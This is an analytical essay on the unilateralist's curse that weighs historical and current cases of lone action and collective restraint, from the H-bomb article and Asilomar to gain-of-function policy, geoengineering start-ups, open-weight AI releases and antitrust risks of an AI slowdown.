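Hardly any of the forum's code-holders had a reason to use their codes, but Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria, wanted rabbits to hunt. In 1859 he had a dozen or two sent from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, and Bostrom and colleagues count Austin's decision among the clearer cases of a unilateral decision that turned out badly.

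The harm is clear, but it is doubtful that the curse caused it, because there is little sign that Austin's neighbours thought rabbits harmful and held back. Colonists were keen to import European animals, and their experience with rabbits had been reassuring. Joel Alves and colleagues (2022) count about 90 earlier introductions, none of which had overrun the mainland. Their genetic study suggests that Austin's rabbits spread because they had wild ancestry. Landowners would probably have voted to allow them, and pooling estimates wouldn't have helped either, because nearly everyone shared the same mistake.

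The hydrogen bomb is a better example, because those who already knew how it worked had all kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues count four governments that knew, though five countries had tested such bombs by 1968. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist writing for The Progressive, a small American political magazine, worked out the mechanism from public sources and interviews. The magazine's staff argued that secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and so fuelled the Cold War. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb, but thought breaking the secrecy was worth that risk. They disagreed with the government about facts, such as how much the article would help a bomb-maker, and about values, such as how far citizens should trust officials with secrets.

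In March 1979 the US government obtained a court order that stopped The Progressive from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had also worked out much of the design. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November. Nobody has publicly traced any country's bomb to the article, so it is hard to say whether the staff were wrong to publish it. But the case shows that a veto over one actor achieves little when others can find the same secret in a library.

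David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that was probably extinct in the wild, from DNA fragments they had ordered by mail. The work cost about $100,000, and Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to sell a smallpox vaccine made from the virus, paid for it. Critics feared that the same method would work for smallpox, which the world had eradicated by 1980. Evans replied that horsepox might make a safer smallpox vaccine, and that the experiment would end the debate about whether anyone could rebuild smallpox, so that governments would prepare for it. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, argued in 2018 that the scientific and commercial case for the work was weak.

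Two leading journals rejected the paper. PLOS ONE published it in January 2018, after the journal's committee on research with dangerous uses approved it. Authors who can submit to one journal after another need only one acceptance, whatever the reasons for the earlier rejections.

### The pause of 1974

In 1974, molecular biologists showed that a research community could put risky experiments on hold. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Eleven of them, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from tumour viruses. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object.

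No one is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines for the research it funded. In August 2026, after nearly 50 years, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards and removes red tape for low-risk work.

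The conditions were unusually favourable to restraint. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, signed the letter. People disagreed mostly about how dangerous the new bacteria would be, which nobody yet knew, and everyone involved wanted the research to resume. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, a question that would have been much more divisive. The rules came under more strain once money and credit for being first were at stake. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

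The feared accidents never happened, and James Watson came to regret signing the letter, but neither fact shows that the pause was a mistake. It delayed the most worrying experiments by about seven months. If the technique's benefits are spread evenly over fifty years, delaying all of them by seven months would lose about 1% of the total. The pause was therefore worth it if it removed a risk of slightly more than 1% of an accident bad enough to cancel all the benefits, and nobody in 1974 could rule out a risk that large.

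### Making viruses more dangerous

Flu researchers also began with a voluntary pause. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, but both teams published their results during it, and the research then resumed.

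The two sides disagreed widely about the facts. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing this work had between a one-in-10,000 and a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. In reply, Fouchier calculated a risk of about one pandemic in 33 billion years. With estimates this far apart, the choice of pooling formula matters a great deal. The arithmetic mean of one in 1,000 and one in 33 billion is about one in 2,000, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in six million. Interests also differed, since Fouchier's career depended on the experiments and Lipsitch's did not, but both sides included people with nothing at stake.

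The American government has since taken over much of the decision. It paused funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017, and in 2025 President Trump ordered a broader suspension. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, forbids federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven results. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines, and re-creating an extinct one. Researchers who fail to report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

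Projects that only might produce such a result can still get funding, but they need several approvals. The researcher and a committee at their institution assess the risks, the funding agency considers the proposal, and a single independent board makes a recommendation. If four reviewers in a row could each stop a project, and each had the standard normal errors used earlier, they would let through fewer than one in a thousand projects worth −1, but only half of those worth +1. Fear of blame could make them stop more of the good ones.

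The American Society for Microbiology made a similar complaint, saying the policy would impede the country's response to infectious diseases. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter oversight, thinks the vague wording could make the policy either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. According to the same article, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

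Without federal funding, a project still needs only one willing sponsor to go ahead. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all American organisations from doing or funding the research would take new legislation. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. The policy covers extinct viruses, but it would not have stopped the horsepox project, because a company paid for that work and a Canadian university carried it out. Agencies' detailed guidance was due in mid-November 2026, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the new system is in place.

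### Mirror bacteria

Biologists who warn against mirror life are trying to agree on restraint before anyone can create it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

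In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about these dangers (CNRS Le journal, *Alerte à la biologie miroir*). One of them, Kate Adamala, had stopped her own work towards a mirror cell. The synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds that preventing it is proving harder than that agreement suggests.

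Researchers still disagree about where to stop. Mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, and making them doesn't require a living mirror cell. But each useful advance, such as a mirror version of the machinery that builds proteins, would also bring a mirror cell closer. Researchers who all oppose making a mirror cell can disagree in good faith about every earlier step, and the most optimistic laboratory will decide how far the field goes. If it goes far enough, making a mirror cell may become easy for many people who took no part in the agreement.

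By late 2026 restraint on mirror life had held, but it had hardly been tested. Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The American policy of July 2026 denies federal money to anyone trying to create a mirror organism. Huxiu reports that no government had banned the research by law and that scientists disagreed about whether a ban would be premature. Agreement should be easier to reach now than later, because nobody has to give up a finished result or a company. But it is harder to keep researchers interested in a rule about something that may be decades away.

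### Companies that want to cool the planet

Make Sunsets, a company with two people and a camper van, was the first to try aerosols in public. It releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Luke Iseman founded the company in 2022 after reading a science-fiction novel in which a billionaire does much the same thing, according to Michigan Public (2024). Iseman says he hopes to cool the earth on a larger scale one day.

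By its own count, the company had released about 0.1 tons by May 2025, according to *Government Action*, a US Environmental Protection Agency web page. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the world by about half a degree, released roughly 150 million times as much. The balloons therefore have no measurable effect on the climate, but they matter because they test whether anyone will stop a company that tries to change it.

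So far, government action has mostly led Make Sunsets to move its launches rather than stop them. Iseman told Inside Climate News that the company stopped launching in Mexico when the government there said it was considering a ban, and that it now launches in California and Nevada (*As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*). In April 2025 the EPA demanded information from the company and began to review whether the agency had the power to halt the launches. Congress has passed no law specifically on solar geoengineering. An older law on weather modification requires ten days' notice, but the agency that receives the notices doesn't regulate the activity. Tennessee banned such releases in 2024 and Florida in 2025, but these bans have little effect on a company that can launch from another state. Make Sunsets may run out of money before any government stops it. *What happened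 to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the company had 13 months of cash left.

Stardust Solutions, a much more serious venture, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as its customers (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). SRM360's tracker *Outdoor Experiments* describes a 2023 presentation in which Stardust told investors that it had already released test particles outdoors at low altitude. The public did not know about this at the time. Stardust says the releases were equipment checks with ordinary materials, such as the white smoke used in air shows, and it reportedly has no current plans for outdoor tests.

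Waiting for a government to place an order is real restraint, because Stardust doesn't decide alone. But one government's order is enough, so the decision passes to the most willing state. Stardust could refuse to sell its particles to a reckless buyer, but that buyer could still use sulphur.

People in the field disagree about both facts and politics. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades of research, nobody can say whether the world could ever use aerosols responsibly. She proposes 45 research activities to find out. Hundreds of researchers had earlier signed a Non-Use Agreement that called for an end to public funding of such research. They doubt that any international system could govern the technology fairly, and better climate models would not settle that doubt. Attitudes may be shifting. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door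 Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a summit in October that drew more than 250 people, who remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

Commercial interest makes it harder to judge the arguments. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, Kushnir and three co-authors (2026) argue that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. One of the co-authors, Amyad Spector, co-founded Stardust. The argument may well be right, since governing a release requires measuring it, but people without a stake in the particles should check it.

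### Publishing the weights of AI models

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gives everyone a copy to run and alter. On 24 July 2026, many companies supported this practice in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that open models spread the benefits of AI, prevent a few firms from controlling it, and give defenders the same tools as attackers. They also conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. Any developer with a strong enough model can release it without the agreement of other developers, and one release is enough to make such a model available to everyone.

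The other side is harder to identify. Anthropic did not sign. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the company published its own position three days later, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said it had never advocated a ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral.

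The best argument for openness is that restrictions are sure to do harm, while the forecasts of catastrophe are uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues on these grounds for permitting open models by default, though it accepts that it may be impossible to withdraw a model whose dangers emerge after release. The reply is that the more uncertain the danger is, the more likely it is that the developer who releases a model has underestimated it.

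Astral Codex Ten offers a reason to wait anyway. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about six months, which gives defenders time to prepare. Governments also tend to ignore warnings and react strongly to the first disaster, so the author would rather save political effort for dangers that give no warning. This treats releases as a series of trials, in which nobody can recall a model but a bad experience with one can stop the release of the next. It works only if danger rises gradually from one model to the next. The author admits that bioterrorism attempts may be too rare to provide such a warning, because models could go from slightly helpful to extremely helpful before anyone makes one.

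A developer can also run trials before the irreversible step. Clark describes in *Import AI 468* how the start-up Thinking Machines prepared its open model Inkling. Four outside organisations tested it, and the company trained versions that would comply with harmful requests, to see the most help a malicious user could get from it. The company found no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models gave. It is also considering releasing models in stages, first as a service that it can switch off and later as weights.

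Much of this dispute is also commercial. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, sells access to closed models and would lose customers to a free rival. OpenAI's signature is slightly stronger evidence because it mainly sells closed models too, though it has also released open ones and had earlier lobbied for licensing of the most advanced models. This doesn't show that anyone is insincere, but it makes the number of signatures a poor guide. Willison counted 235 companies. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, because so many gain from cheap models, they would amount to about two independent opinions.

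Private gain also makes a harmful release more likely. Suppose each of five developers adds a commercial benefit equal to one standard error to its honest estimate of the common good. The chance that at least one of them releases a model whose true value to the world is one standard error below zero then rises from 58% to 97%. Better information would not remove the commercial benefit. It is therefore useful to ask any company what evidence would change its position, since a company that can't name any is probably defending its business.

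### When the law stands in the way

Developers who want to hold back together face a different obstacle, the risk of a lawsuit. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published the letter Pacing the Frontier. Willison reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers saw the leaders' public support for slowing down as an unlawful agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

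American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers harmed by one can sue for three times their losses. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which it said would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that defendants can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

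Antitrust law therefore treats the remedies for the curse differently. A company that discounts its own estimate and independently decides to hold back doesn't break the law, even if its rivals do the same. But if five companies agree that none will train a larger model until three of them approve, they have agreed to limit what they produce. Competitors are generally allowed to ask the government for a rule together, so Pacing the Frontier should be fairly safe legally. A government rule would also bind companies that had refused to join.

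Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to restrain themselves. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back devices that reduce pollution, a form of collective restraint that left the public breathing dirtier air. The carmakers settled the case. If leading AI developers slowed down together, they would also save the cost of competing, and a court would find it hard to tell whether they had acted to prevent a catastrophe or to increase their profits.

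Even if this lawsuit fails, the threat of being sued may lead lawyers to advise companies not to discuss a slowdown at all. It could also keep companies from sharing the information a slowdown needs. A government inspector could collect that information so that rivals don't have to exchange it directly. In Clark's summary, *Racing to Ruin* models two firms in a race where the danger comes from self-interest rather than honest error. If the firms don't trust each other enough, they race until disaster. If they can monitor each other well, each is tempted to wait until the other has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make an early stop harder to achieve.

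Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which most experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may share test results and warnings, but it would help much less with an agreement to stop training, which the strictest approval rule would require.

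### What the record leaves out

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. Bostrom and colleagues describe how he vowed to tell nobody, and they find it plausible that others did the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany might be building a bomb and told his colleagues, which helped start Britain's bomb project. People know about his silence because he ended it and later talked about it, so a physicist who kept the secret for life would be missing from histories of the bomb.

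When researchers agree to stop publishing, outsiders sometimes notice. In 1939 Leo Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results on nuclear fission secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. After American physicists agreed to withhold their papers in 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the journals had stopped discussing fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

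Most private restraint leaves no record, so nobody can calculate how often restraint fails. Suppose historians know of ten harmful acts by people who went ahead alone and two public pauses that held. Those known cases would fit a failure rate of about 45% if people also held back privately on ten other occasions, or about 1% if they did so a thousand times.

The record also distorts comparisons between remedies. Historians know about Asilomar because scientists who organise a pause publish letters and hold conferences. Someone who discounts an estimate and drops a project, or who quietly follows a friend's advice, leaves nothing to study. Public agreements may therefore seem more important than they are. Bostrom and colleagues also chose their cases to illustrate the curse, which makes it look even more common.

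The cases can show how a particular kind of restraint breaks down. The Progressive's opponents stopped one publisher when others had the same information, and Mexico's threat of a ban moved the balloons to another country. These failures are worth knowing about even if they are rare, but they can't show that people hold back too little in general. Nor can Asilomar show that a pause would hold among companies with billions of dollars at stake.

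Better records would make restraint easier to study. Under the American policy of July 2026, the board that reviews risky projects must publish an annual report on its recommendations, and agencies must keep researchers' written declarations for audit. In a few years, historians may be able to count the projects that the board turned down as well as those that went ahead, but they still won't be able to count the researchers who thought of a dangerous experiment and decided not to propose it.
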